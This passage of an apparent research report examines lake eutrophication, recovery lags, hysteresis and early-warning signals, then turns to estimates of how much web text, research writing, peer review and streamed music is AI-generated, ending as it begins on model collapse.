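Some of these difficulties have led scientists to ask whether managers should cut nitrogen as well as phosphorus. Schindler argues against it, citing an experiment in Lake 227 in Ontario, which researchers fertilised with both nutrients for 21 years and then with phosphorus alone for 22 years. The algae did not decline, because bacteria took nitrogen from the air and the lake recycled it. Jeppesen and colleagues favour reducing both nutrients in shallow lakes. They cite Danish lakes with moderate phosphorus levels,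 where underwater plants tended to disappear once summer nitrogen exceeded 1 to 2 milligrams per litre. The two positions conflict only in part, because the experiment is strong evidence that cutting nitrogen alone does not reduce algae, but it did not test whether less nitrogen helps plants return to a shallow lake.

One estimate put the cost of controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea at 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

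### Shagawa Lake

Shagawa Lake in northern Minnesota received wastewater from the town of Ely for roughly 80 years. *A Six-Year Water, Phosphorus, and Nitrogen Budget for Shagawa Lake, Minnesota* (Malueg, Larsen and colleagues, 1975) reports measurements of what entered and left the lake from 1967 to 1972. Ely's wastewater supplied 2 per cent of the water but about 80 per cent of the phosphorus. The main tributary, the Burntside River, supplied 66 per cent of the water and 11 per cent of the phosphorus. About 30 per cent of the incoming phosphorus stayed in the lake.

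Shagawa was a good test of what a large cut in phosphorus could do, because nearly all the excess came from one pipe and the main river was fairly clean. In 1973 Ely got an advanced treatment plant that reduced the phosphorus entering the lake by 80 per cent.

Before the cut, Shagawa Lake's annual average phosphorus concentration was between 30 and 60 micrograms per litre. If it had fallen in proportion to the input, it would have dropped to between 6 and 12. But *Analysis of Sediment Characteristics and Total Phosphorus Models for Shagawa Lake* (1999) reports that the lake recovered less than expected because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus. According to Resilience Alliance's *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, the low-oxygen conditions had not reversed by 1981.

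Eight years is too short to show that a lake is stuck, and Shagawa has improved since then. In 2024 a local newspaper, the Timberjay, reported on a water-quality review of five nearby lakes. Fall Lake, which receives Shagawa's outflow, was the only one whose trophic state, a measure based mostly on algae, had improved over the previous ten years. The article, *Testing offers mostly good news for White Iron chain*, attributed this to the continuing clean-up of Shagawa, where the old discharge still had effects but conditions were getting better.

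Shagawa still has bad blooms in some summers. The Timberjay's *Blue green and stinky* describes an unusually strong one during a hot, dry summer, when the state was receiving reports of blooms in many other lakes. A state official thought the weather had probably worsened conditions across Minnesota, so the bloom is weak evidence that Shagawa is relapsing.

Half a century after the cut, the lake therefore seems to be recovering slowly, which fits a long lag better than hysteresis.

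### Why observers can miss a recovery

Schindler lists some of the lakes that recovered after people controlled their phosphorus inputs, including Washington, Constance, Geneva, Zurich, Maggiore, Ontario, Erie and several large Swedish lakes. The list shows that many kinds of lake can recover, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate because it contains only successes.

Some entries also involved changes other than better treatment. Gravenhurst Bay in Ontario had algal blooms and too little oxygen. Muskoka Watershed Council's *Phosphorus can be cleaned up from Muskoka's lakes* describes how wastewater treatment improved and the discharge was moved out of the bay into the main part of Lake Muskoka in the 1990s. The bay recovered, partly because the discharge had been moved.

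According to Schindler, full recovery can take 10 to 40 years longer than expected. He calls these delays hysteresis, but most of the causes he gives, such as phosphorus stored in sediment and farm soil, would produce what this report calls a lag. In some shallow lakes, sediment supplies 90 per cent of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer. He warns that where a cut seems to have failed, monitoring may have ended before the recovery became visible.

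In Rostherne Mere, a deep English lake, phosphorus fell to a third or less of its former level after managers reduced the sources, but algae did not decline. Twelve years later, the water still contained more than 150 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, most of it in a dissolved form that algae could readily use. This was more than the algae needed, so their growth was probably limited by a shortage of light. In such a lake, phosphorus can fall for years before the algae respond.

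Phosphorus in Rostherne Mere was still declining slowly when the record ended. If the decline had continued, the algae should have started to decrease by 2012. But the ecologist Brian Moss could not continue monitoring the lake after he retired. He suspected that fertiliser from nearby farms had stopped the decline while the water quality was still poor. Nobody could tell from the record whether the lake needed more time or stricter controls on farming.

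It is also hard to predict how low phosphorus must go. Schindler considers a decline in algae unlikely in badly degraded lakes until total phosphorus is below 50 micrograms per litre. But Jeppesen and colleagues found large declines in some shallow lakes while phosphorus was still above 300. In shallow lakes, the first improvements tended to come in spring and autumn, because the sediment released most of its phosphorus in summer. Programmes that sample only in summer, as many do, can miss these early improvements.

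The simulations of Lake Mendota suggest that recovery takes even longer when phosphorus inputs decline gradually. The University of Wisconsin–Madison described five phases. Most measures of water quality lag behind the cuts for the first 40 to 50 years, after which improvement speeds up, slows again and levels off. A city that judged the policy after 20 years might abandon it before most of the benefits arrived.

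### Measures inside the lake

Managers who do not want to wait for a lake to recover, or who suspect that waiting will not be enough, can treat the lake itself by removing fish, binding phosphorus chemically, dredging the sediment or replanting the bed.

Removing fish is meant to break the feedback that keeps shallow lakes murky. The water can clear within weeks, which may allow plants to return. But removing fish does not change the nutrient loading, so the equations imply that the effect can last only if the lake has a stable clear state at its current loading.

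Hilt and colleagues reviewed 49 shallow lakes in northern Europe and found that many lakes treated in this way became murky again after some years. The table gives six examples.

| Lake | What managers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zwemlust, Netherlands | Drained the lake and removed all fish in 1987, then added pike and rudd | Clear 1988–1996, murky 1997–1999; second fish removal in 1999 |
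| Væng, Denmark | Removed fish in 1986–1988 and again in 2007–2009 | Clear 1989–1996, murky 1997–2009, clear again from 2010 |
| Western Ringsjön, Sweden | Removed about half of the carp-family fish in 1992 | Murky 2000–2005 |
| Loenderveense Plas, Netherlands | Removed 95 per cent of the fish in 2004–2005 | No return to murky water reported by 2018 |
| Wolderwijd, Netherlands | Flushed the lake with nutrient-poor water in the 1980s, then removed fish from 1990 | No return to murky water reported by 2018 |
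| Cockshoot Broad, England | Cut the lake off from its river, removed sediment and repeatedly removed fish | Clear throughout 1990–2012 |

The three relapses came within about ten years. Two of the three lasting successes combined fish removal with measures that reduced nutrients, but at Loenderveense Plas a single thorough removal was enough for more than a decade. The lake Noorddiep stayed clear for at least eight years after fish removal, even though its water contained 250 micrograms of phosphorus per litre.

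Jeppesen and colleagues advise caution about removing fish. In 82 per cent of their lakes with fish data, the quantity of fish fell after the nutrient cut alone, and in 80 per cent the share of predatory fish rose. Major changes often took less than 10 to 15 years. Removing fish can therefore speed up a change that would have happened anyway. It may also have a long-term drawback in lakes that flush quickly. Murky water carries phosphorus out through the outflow, but when the water is clear, more of the phosphorus settles and stays in the lake. If the lake later becomes murky again, its sediment may hold more phosphorus than it would have if the fish had not been removed.

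Another treatment binds phosphorus in the sediment, often with alum, an aluminium compound that settles on the lake bed. Unlike iron, aluminium holds phosphate even when oxygen runs out.

Crews treated Fish Lake in Maple Grove, Minnesota, with alum in 2017 and 2019. The treatments lowered its phosphorus load by 1,400 pounds, against a target of 310, and average water clarity increased from one metre to three. The whole plan cost about $375,000. The Star Tribune's *In an uncommon turnaround, Maple Grove's Fish Lake will get off state's impaired waters list* reported that the lake had enough alum to meet its water-quality goals for another 20 years. The lake may need another treatment if nutrients continue to flow in.

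Nearby LeMay Lake received alum in 2015, and the water began to improve. The city of Eagan then spent several more years on the harder and more expensive work of reducing the phosphorus that storms washed in. It enlarged a treatment basin, built an iron and sand filter, and in 2021 installed an underground system that lets stormwater soak into the ground. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Reducing phosphorus is a key to helping metro area lakes* gives the lake's phosphorus level as 27 parts per billion (about 27 micrograms per litre).

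Dredging removes stored phosphorus from the lake, but its results vary. Managers of Finjasjön in Sweden began cutting nutrients in 1970 and dredged the lake in 1987, but it cleared only in 1994, after they began removing fish in 1992. At Barton Broad in England, years of removing phosphorus from wastewater brought only a partial recovery, with sparse plants. Lasting clear water came after dredging in 1996. In the Dutch lake IJzeren Man, managers removed the fish and the sediment in 1989. Plants covered half the lake within two months, but the water had started to turn murky again by 1995.

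Plants do not always come back when the water clears. The mud may contain too few seeds, water birds may eat the new shoots, or thread-like algae may take over the lake bed. Managers can replant and use fences to keep fish and birds away while the plants take root. Schindler mentions such protection as a possible remedy but gives no figures on how often it works.

The same review of 49 shallow lakes suggests that cutting nutrients is still necessary but often takes decades to work. Hilt and colleagues list 21 cases in which managers reduced the nutrients entering the lake. By 2018, five lakes had reached a stable, clear state, and two more had done so after managers also removed sediment or fish. Ten had not reached that state, and the outcome in the other four was uncertain. Many were stuck at an intermediate stage, with clear water in spring and murky water in late summer. A few kinds of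 pondweed can live in such lakes because they finish growing before the water turns green.

These figures probably overstate the success of restoration, because the researchers chose lakes that already showed at least partial recovery. Even so, about half had not become reliably clear. Plants returned to Steinhuder Meer in Germany in 1999, after wastewater treatment improved, but the lake turned murky again around 2009.

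### Recent recoveries and relapses

Pollution of Lake of the Woods, on the border between Minnesota and Canada, peaked in the mid-twentieth century. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *New MPCA-funded research finds cleaner conditions in Lake of the Woods* gives average phosphorus concentrations of 36 micrograms per litre in 2008, 39 in 2015 and 32 in 2025, all above the state's standard of 30. One of the agency's project managers described the lake as "slowly working through what's there." The agency attributes the cleaner conditions to better wastewater treatment, less industrial waste and better land use.

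Bloom trends differ across the lake. In 2026 yourkenora.ca's *Phosphorus management plan for Rainy Lake basin expected in 2027* reported that blooms around Kenora, on the Canadian side, were lasting longer, well into autumn. The lake's average can improve while one area gets worse, and a longer warm season gives algae more time to grow even with slightly less phosphorus.

Lake Erie's relapse is the most prominent. The lake is first on the 2012 list of recovered lakes, but in 2014 Toledo told its residents not to drink their tap water because of a toxic bloom. Great Lakes Now carried a report in August 2024 that toxic blooms were still a problem. The US and Canadian governments are still trying to reduce the phosphorus entering the lake, according to their *Annex 4 Progress Report of the Parties 2025* (2026).

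Shagawa's largest source of nutrients was a single pipe, and once the town had dealt with it, the main remaining task was to wait while the sediment released the nutrients it had stored. The two governments responsible for Erie, however, still have to reduce the nutrients flowing into it, so its blooms alone do not show that the lake would stay degraded if they succeeded.

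## Whether lakes have true tipping points, and whether one can be seen coming

Some shallow lakes probably have a tipping point, but most large lake datasets show gradual change. The difference affects what cutting pollution can achieve. If the amount of algae simply follows the amount of phosphorus, cutting phosphorus will clear the water, even if it takes years, but if a lake has two stable states, the same cut may leave it murky.

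### Evidence for two stable states

The best evidence for tipping points comes from individual shallow lakes, such as Lake Veluwe and the gravel pits at Great Linford. Lake Scientist's *Alternative Stable States In Large Shallow Lakes* describes such lakes as demonstrations of alternative stable states, but says the evidence is less clear for large shallow lakes.

How common such cases are is a separate question. Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, collected 135 papers on lakes, rivers and wetlands. They searched for terms such as "threshold" and "regime shift" (a large and lasting change in how an ecosystem works), so their sample favoured reports of abrupt change. Fifty papers claimed field evidence of a regime shift. Of these, 18 compared different places instead of following one place over time, and a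 few others relied on short experiments or presented too little data.

That left 27 papers. Of these, 19 reported a non-linear response, 10 reported possible hysteresis and two reported irreversible change. One of those two concerned streams that had lost their amphibians and the other a wetland restoration, so neither was about a lake.

Only 5 of the 19 papers followed the ecosystem after the pressure eased. The other 14 stopped while the pressure was still present, so they could document a decline but not test whether recovery would follow a different path.

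Some lakes also changed too easily for either state to count as stable. At Lake Major in Hungary, managers drained the water and removed much of the fish stock in 1999–2000. The lake was clear and full of plants by 2005–2006, but murky again by 2007. Many shallow lakes on the Boreal Plain of western Canada switched between being dominated by plants and by algae from one year to the next, because harsh winters kept resetting their plant and animal life.

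Other changes can look like hysteresis. Plants may disappear because the water becomes murky, then fail to return because people keep the water level too steady for the seeds to germinate. Capon and colleagues point out that such a lake may have the same nutrient threshold for collapse and recovery. Its plants need a period of low water as well as clearer water to return.

### The challenge from 902 lakes

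Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*. They assembled 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes with a mean depth of 3 metres or less, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States. Each average covered the water's phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae.

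Lakes with the same phosphorus level can have very different amounts of algae in a single year. The scatter might reflect two stable states, or just differences between years in things like ice cover and fish numbers. Averaging over several years helps distinguish these explanations. Differences between years cancel out, which moves the lakes closer to a single line relating algae to phosphorus. But a lake that stays in one state for years stays far from that line, however many years are averaged.

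Davidson and colleagues tested whether nutrients explained more of the variation in algae when the data were averaged over more years, whether the lakes separated into two groups around the fitted line, and whether the chlorophyll values themselves formed two clusters. They ran the same tests on simulated lakes. In those with two stable states, longer averages did not improve the fit and the two groups became more distinct, while in those with one state the fit improved and no groups appeared.

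The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with one state. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages, and the lakes did not form two groups. The results were broadly similar when the researchers analysed each country separately or looked only at intermediate nutrient levels, though only 27 lakes had five-year averages in that range.

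This is strong evidence against the idea that most shallow lakes spend years in one of two states at the same phosphorus level, but weaker evidence about any particular lake. In the main simulation, all the lakes shared the same two states, which were far apart. At 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, a clear lake averaged 40 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre and a murky one 170. Real lakes differ in depth, fish and exposure to wind, so their thresholds probably differ too, which would blur the pattern. The 99 lakes may also be unusual. Even in single years, phosphorus explained much more of the variation among them than the 44 per cent it explained among all 902 lakes.

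In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Daniel Graeber, one of the researchers, argued that adding predatory fish cannot keep a shallow lake clear in the long term, because there is no second stable state for it to settle into, and that the only lasting remedy is to reduce nutrient inputs. Many lakes did relapse within about ten years of fish removal, but Loenderveense Plas had no reported relapse after more than a decade. That fits the older theory better, unless the lake's nutrient level was already low enough for clear water.

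### Outside loading and phosphorus in the water

Davidson and colleagues compared algae with the phosphorus already in the water. That is the right comparison for the feedback loop in shallow lakes, where plants, fish and mud can keep the water clear or murky at a given phosphorus concentration. But managers control the phosphorus entering a lake, and internal loading can raise the concentration far above what the inflow alone would produce.

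In the lake equation with b = 0.52 and a loading of 0.05, phosphorus can settle at 0.13 or at 1.31, depending on the lake's history. If algae increase in proportion to phosphorus, both outcomes fall on the same straight line in a graph of algae against phosphorus, but in a graph of algae against loading, one is about ten times as high as the other. Algae could therefore follow phosphorus perfectly even in a lake that responds to pollution with strong hysteresis.

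The test for clusters of chlorophyll values has some bearing on this possibility. Lakes of this kind would rarely settle at intermediate phosphorus levels, so their chlorophyll values should form two clusters. But the clusters would be visible only if the lakes had similar thresholds. If the thresholds differed, one lake could contain as much phosphorus when clear as another does when murky, which would fill the gap between the clusters.

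Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that phosphorus stored in sediment may delay a lake's response to a cut in outside supply. They also had no data on deep lakes, where loss of oxygen at the bottom helps release this stored phosphorus into the water.

Andersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model*, used a computer model of Lake Hinge in Denmark to examine how the lake responds to phosphorus loading from outside. Earlier versions of the model treated a lake as a box of uniform depth, so plants had enough light either everywhere or nowhere. The new version had 16 layers of water, each touching its own part of the lake bed, which allowed plants to return to the shallow edges first. As phosphorus loading fell, the simulated lake recovered more gradually than in earlier versions, but some hysteresis remained.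 The assumption of uniform depth may therefore explain much of the sudden change in the older simulations.

### The wider dispute over thresholds

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) looked for thresholds on land, in fresh water and in the sea. It drew on 24 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), divided into 36 datasets with 4,601 measured effects. The environmental pressures studied included fertiliser, warming, fishing and land-use change.

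In 23 of the 36 datasets, the response changed as the pressure increased. In eight, the spread of responses also changed, but only three of these fitted the pattern expected above a threshold. Those three covered the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbes. The responses did not split into two groups in any of the 36 datasets.

Hillebrand and colleagues do not conclude that thresholds are absent, because their tests soon failed to detect known thresholds in simulated data when they added random variation. They object that managers cannot use a threshold nobody can locate to judge how much pressure is safe, and that people who expect one may underestimate the damage below it. Even the weakest pressures in their data sometimes came with more than fivefold changes.

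In *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021), Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues replied that pooling data from ecosystems with different thresholds hides all of the thresholds. They also argued that people can use a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, people who harvested a shared resource avoided a threshold once they knew it existed. The reply predates the study of 902 lakes, but its objection to pooling also applies to that study.

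Other defenders point to long records preserved in sediment. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* describes several past cases of ecosystems reorganising in response to outside pressures. Capon and colleagues left such records out of their review because the records often show only roughly which pressures acted and when. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as evidence. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* similarly notes that many single studies report thresholds while a synthesis across studies does not.

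The theory is still widely used. *A multi-realm perspective on applying potential tipping points to environmental decision-making* (2023) recommends that managers keep working with tipping points despite imperfect knowledge. *Preferential nitrogen retention characterizes current eutrophication in United States lakes* reports that measures of nutrient processing switched back and forth in many of the 121 lakes it covers, and interprets this as consistent with an approaching critical point. But the Canadian lakes also switched back and forth without having two stable states, so switching alone is weak evidence of an approaching critical point.

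### Why recovery slows near a threshold

If a lake does have a collapse threshold, it may recover more slowly from small disturbances as it nears that threshold, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Suppose a storm washes in a little extra phosphorus. Far from the threshold, the lake loses the surplus quickly. Nearer the threshold, recycling replaces more of what the lake loses, so the surplus lasts longer. At the threshold, the extra recycling cancels out the extra loss, and the lake no longer recovers.

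They rarely see a single disturbance fade undisturbed, because new ones keep arriving. They look instead for two changes in the statistics of repeated measurements. A simple equation describes how far a lake is from its resting level from one measurement to the next:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + new shock

The number φ is the share of a deviation that remains after one time unit. It is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each measurement resembles the one before. If the shocks have variance s², the deviations have variance

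s² / (1 − φ²)

As recovery slows, φ rises towards 1. Successive measurements become more alike, and their variance grows because more of each shock remains when the next one arrives.

The table applies this to two lakes that follow the lake equation, with small shocks arriving once per time unit.

| Lake | Loading | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation (φ) | Variance (multiples of s²) |
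|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.52, collapses at 0.074 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| b = 0.52, collapses at 0.074 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| b = 0.52, collapses at 0.074 | 0.07 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| b = 0.70, never collapses | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| b = 0.70, never collapses | 0.154 | 13.7 | 0.95 | 10.4 |

The first lake gives a clear warning before it collapses. But the second lake, which has no tipping point, gives an even stronger one at the loading where its phosphorus rises most steeply. So a warning can show that a large change is near without showing whether it would be hard to reverse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, also note that these signals can precede non-catastrophic changes.

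### The experiments at Peter Lake

Peter Lake in Michigan covers 2.7 hectares but is almost 20 metres deep. An earthen dike separates it from Paul Lake, which researchers leave alone for comparison.

In the first warning experiment, researchers gradually added largemouth bass over three years to a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. The bass ate the small fish until the lake settled into a new food web dominated by bass. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signals appeared more than a year before this change was complete. The experiment was a favourable test because the researchers had caused the change themselves and knew what to look for. They also tracked the lake only while they were adding bass, and did not test whether the old food web would return if the bass were gone.

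In 2015 researchers tried to act on a warning in Peter Lake, which *Time scale of resilience loss* describes as normally clear and low in nutrients. They added phosphorus and nitrogen every day from 1 June, starting with 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, while sensors took readings every five minutes. For comparison, they also monitored an unfertilised lake and one that they fertilised continuously.

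When the signals in Peter Lake passed limits set in advance, the researchers stopped adding nutrients. The University of Virginia reported that the algae soon declined to levels like those in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the continuously fertilised one. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The ecologist Michael Pace, who led the study, said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that such warnings can help if managers can reduce nutrients or treat the algae quickly, but that it would be better to cut nutrients from the start. Two weeks was enough at Peter Lake because the researchers controlled all the added nutrients. Around Lake Mendota, enriched soil would keep washing into the water long after a warning.

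Researchers had also fertilised Peter Lake in earlier experiments, but it was still normally low in nutrients. Its quick recovery is therefore weak evidence about lakes that people have polluted heavily for decades.

Warning signals can also appear across a lake's surface. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that the variance between locations and the similarity of neighbouring locations both changed before a bloom that researchers had induced. They found no such changes in an unfertilised lake.

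Early warning depends on frequent, detailed measurements. Stephen Carpenter, who worked on the first experiment, thinks such monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

### False alarms and missed shifts

Warnings have been much less reliable in ordinary monitoring records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton from nine lakes around the world. They analyzed drifting algae and the tiny animals that eat them separately, giving 18 cases. The data fit a shift between two stable states in only four cases, and the researchers call even these classifications a best guess.

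One of the four was the algae in Lake Washington. Other researchers say these algae declined in proportion to phosphorus, but O'Brien and colleagues compared them with a combined measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. Whether a lake appears to have a tipping point can therefore depend on which pressure researchers choose.

They then tested whether warning methods could tell the four cases from the rest. Most methods did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, was right about 71 per cent of the time with yearly data, but the uncertainty range included chance. With monthly data it was right about 59 per cent of the time. One common method was right only 29 per cent of the time with yearly data.

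The machine-learning model EWSNet illustrates the trade-off between missed shifts and false alarms. One version recognised about 90 per cent of approaching shifts, but it also gave warnings for records with no approaching shift: 80 per cent of them with monthly data and 94 per cent with yearly data. The study had 44 records from before a shift and 242 others, so at those rates more than four-fifths of the warnings would be false. A version with differently scaled training data raised far fewer false alarms but missed about 90 per cent of the shifts.

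EWSNet might still be useful where missing a collapse would be much worse than responding to a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues did not adapt it to each system, as its developers recommend, so they may have underestimated how well it can perform.

Some collapses give no warning of this kind, even with perfect data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that recovery may not slow beforehand if a sudden shock pushes a system out of its stable state, or if conditions change faster than the system can follow. In the lake with b = 0.52, a large storm could cause a collapse at a loading of 0.05, where small disturbances still fade quickly. In some models, recovery speeds up before a collapse, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

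### How to test for hysteresis

A record of decline, however sudden, cannot establish hysteresis. O'Brien and colleagues explain that a steep but reversible response can look the same until the pressure eases or the system recovers. Researchers therefore need to follow a system as the pressure rises and as it falls, and compare its condition at the same level of pressure in both phases.

Researchers must also measure the pressure they want to draw conclusions about. To find out whether less pollution would restore a lake, they need records of the phosphorus entering it, because the concentration in the water also includes phosphorus that the sediment has released.

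A lake needs time to settle before its paths of collapse and recovery can be compared. Müggelsee could have seemed stuck in 2005, but by 2014 it was reliably clear. If a lake keeps improving while its loading stays constant, the difference between the paths may only be a lag. If it has stopped changing and is still worse than it was at the same loading before the collapse, hysteresis is the better explanation. Showing that damage is irreversible requires that it remain after the pressure has fallen to zero. Capon and colleagues ask for records longer than a generation of the organisms involved, but phosphorus stored in sediment may make decades of records necessary.

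Other conditions must stay roughly the same, which is hard to arrange in a real lake. At Lake Veluwe, bream and phosphorus both declined, so the concentration at which plants came back may not be the recovery threshold for phosphorus alone. Natural variation sometimes helps. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* suggests that a longer record covering both wet and dry years would allow a proper test at Lake Sanabria, where low rainfall reduces flushing.

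Researchers can test for two stable states more quickly by keeping the pressure constant, pushing the system into the other state and then leaving it alone. If it stays there for much longer than its slowest parts take to adjust, both states are stable at that pressure. Removing fish at Great Linford was such a test, though six years of clear water may not be enough to settle the question.

The same comparison would work for a skill that people practise less because they use AI. Researchers would measure the skill at a certain level of AI use while use was growing, and again after use had fallen back to that level and people had been given time to relearn. They can't take the second measurement while AI use keeps growing.

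## AI-generated content in the public record, and trust in that record

AI now writes or edits a large share of new web pages, but this material makes up a much smaller share of what people read. Most of the damage to the record looks repairable as long as older, cleaner copies survive. It is less clear whether people's trust would return, because nobody has tracked trust while the amount of fake or machine-written material was falling.

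### How much of the record AI writes

Some estimates of the share of AI text count only new pages, while others count every page still online. The share among new pages is like the phosphorus entering a lake (its loading), and the share among all pages is like the phosphorus already in the water.

Two studies measure AI-generated text in new online material. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English websites when they first appeared in the Internet Archive.

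Two other studies used Common Crawl to estimate the AI-generated share of all web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) checked 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checked 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026 and corrected its estimates for detector errors.

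Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI text and sometimes miss AI text. AI text was rare before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so researchers measure false alarms by running a detector on pages from before then.

| Source | Pages counted | AI share (%) | Human text wrongly flagged (%) | AI text missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50 (mainly AI) | 1.4–1.8 | 0.1–2.0 |
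| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35 | close to 0 | no correction |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10 | about 1 | no correction |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages, August 2026 | 33 | 4.5 | about 28 |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24 | varies by language | about 28 in English, 64 in other languages |

Graphite's low error rates come from an easy test. Its researchers had three AI models write articles from short summaries, and did not test drafts that people had edited. Visokay and colleagues tested their main detector on text from many AI models, and it missed more than a quarter of the English AI text.

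If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct a raw count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of pages as AI-generated, as in Pew's sample. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text (the false-positive rate) and catches 72.5 per cent of AI text (the detection rate), the true share of AI-generated pages would be (10 − 1)/(72.5 − 1), or about 13 per cent.

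That is still far below 33 per cent, even though both teams used the same detector and the same archive. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for publishing uncorrected counts, but the correction seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Differences in method may explain more. Pew analysed all the body text on each page, whereas the other team extracted the main text and dropped the roughly 42 per cent of pages where it had fewer than 500 characters. The detector also raised more false alarms in their study, which suggests they set it to be more sensitive. For now, the AI share of all English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

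The two teams agree more closely on where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 30 per cent of .com pages but only 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Pew's figures were about 9 per cent and 1 per cent. AI text was also less common on the sites that other important sites link to most. It appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

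Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of existing pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Graphite, however, found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near half since early 2025. If that were true of all new pages, the share among existing pages would rise towards half more and more slowly. The findings may differ because Visokay and colleagues count every kind of page and include text that AI only edited.

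Some help from AI has become normal in research papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10 per cent of papers published in 2024 showed signs of it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share at almost 90 per cent for biomedical papers by the end of 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports 87 per cent, with a range of 77 to 95, for astronomy papers in the first half of 2026. Different methods may account for part of the rise.

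The astronomy estimate is based on how often words typical of AI appear across many papers, so it has no error rate for a single paper. It also assumes that researchers who do not declare their use of AI leave the same traces as those who do. Almost all the declarations mention grammar, clarity or language editing, so AI may have played only a small part in writing the papers counted in the 87 per cent.

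Estimates of how many peer reviews are AI-generated depend heavily on the detector. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram classified 21 per cent of the 2026 reviews for ICLR, a major AI conference, as fully AI-generated and 43 per cent as fully human. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's detector labelled 24 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the other labelled only 5 per cent. They disagreed mostly about reviews that combined human and AI work. Nobody knows who wrote these reviews, so nobody can calculate either detector's error rate on them.

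### What people read and hear

The music service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and listening. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and many of those streams were faked to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

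Six months earlier, when AI uploads were about 75,000 a day, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the same range of 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Uploads then grew by about a fifth without an obvious change in listening, though the share of streams could have changed within that range.

Deezer helps keep the figure low by labelling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. By August 2026 it had detected and excluded 42 million of them. Its figures therefore do not measure how much AI music people would hear without a filter. Listeners would probably not avoid it by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent of people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test.

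Search results show a similar but smaller gap between what is published and what is read. In June 2025 about half of new articles were mainly AI-generated, but Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that they made up 14 per cent of the articles on the first two pages of Google results and 7 per cent of those ranked first. They made up 18 per cent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and by Perplexity, an AI search service. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human-written articles, so the corrected share in Google results would be closer to 10 per cent. The firm suspects that companies stopped increasing their output of AI articles because the articles ranked poorly.

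Even pages with few readers can affect later AI models, because developers collect web text in bulk for training.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Chance alone can cause much of it, even if no model makes a mistake.

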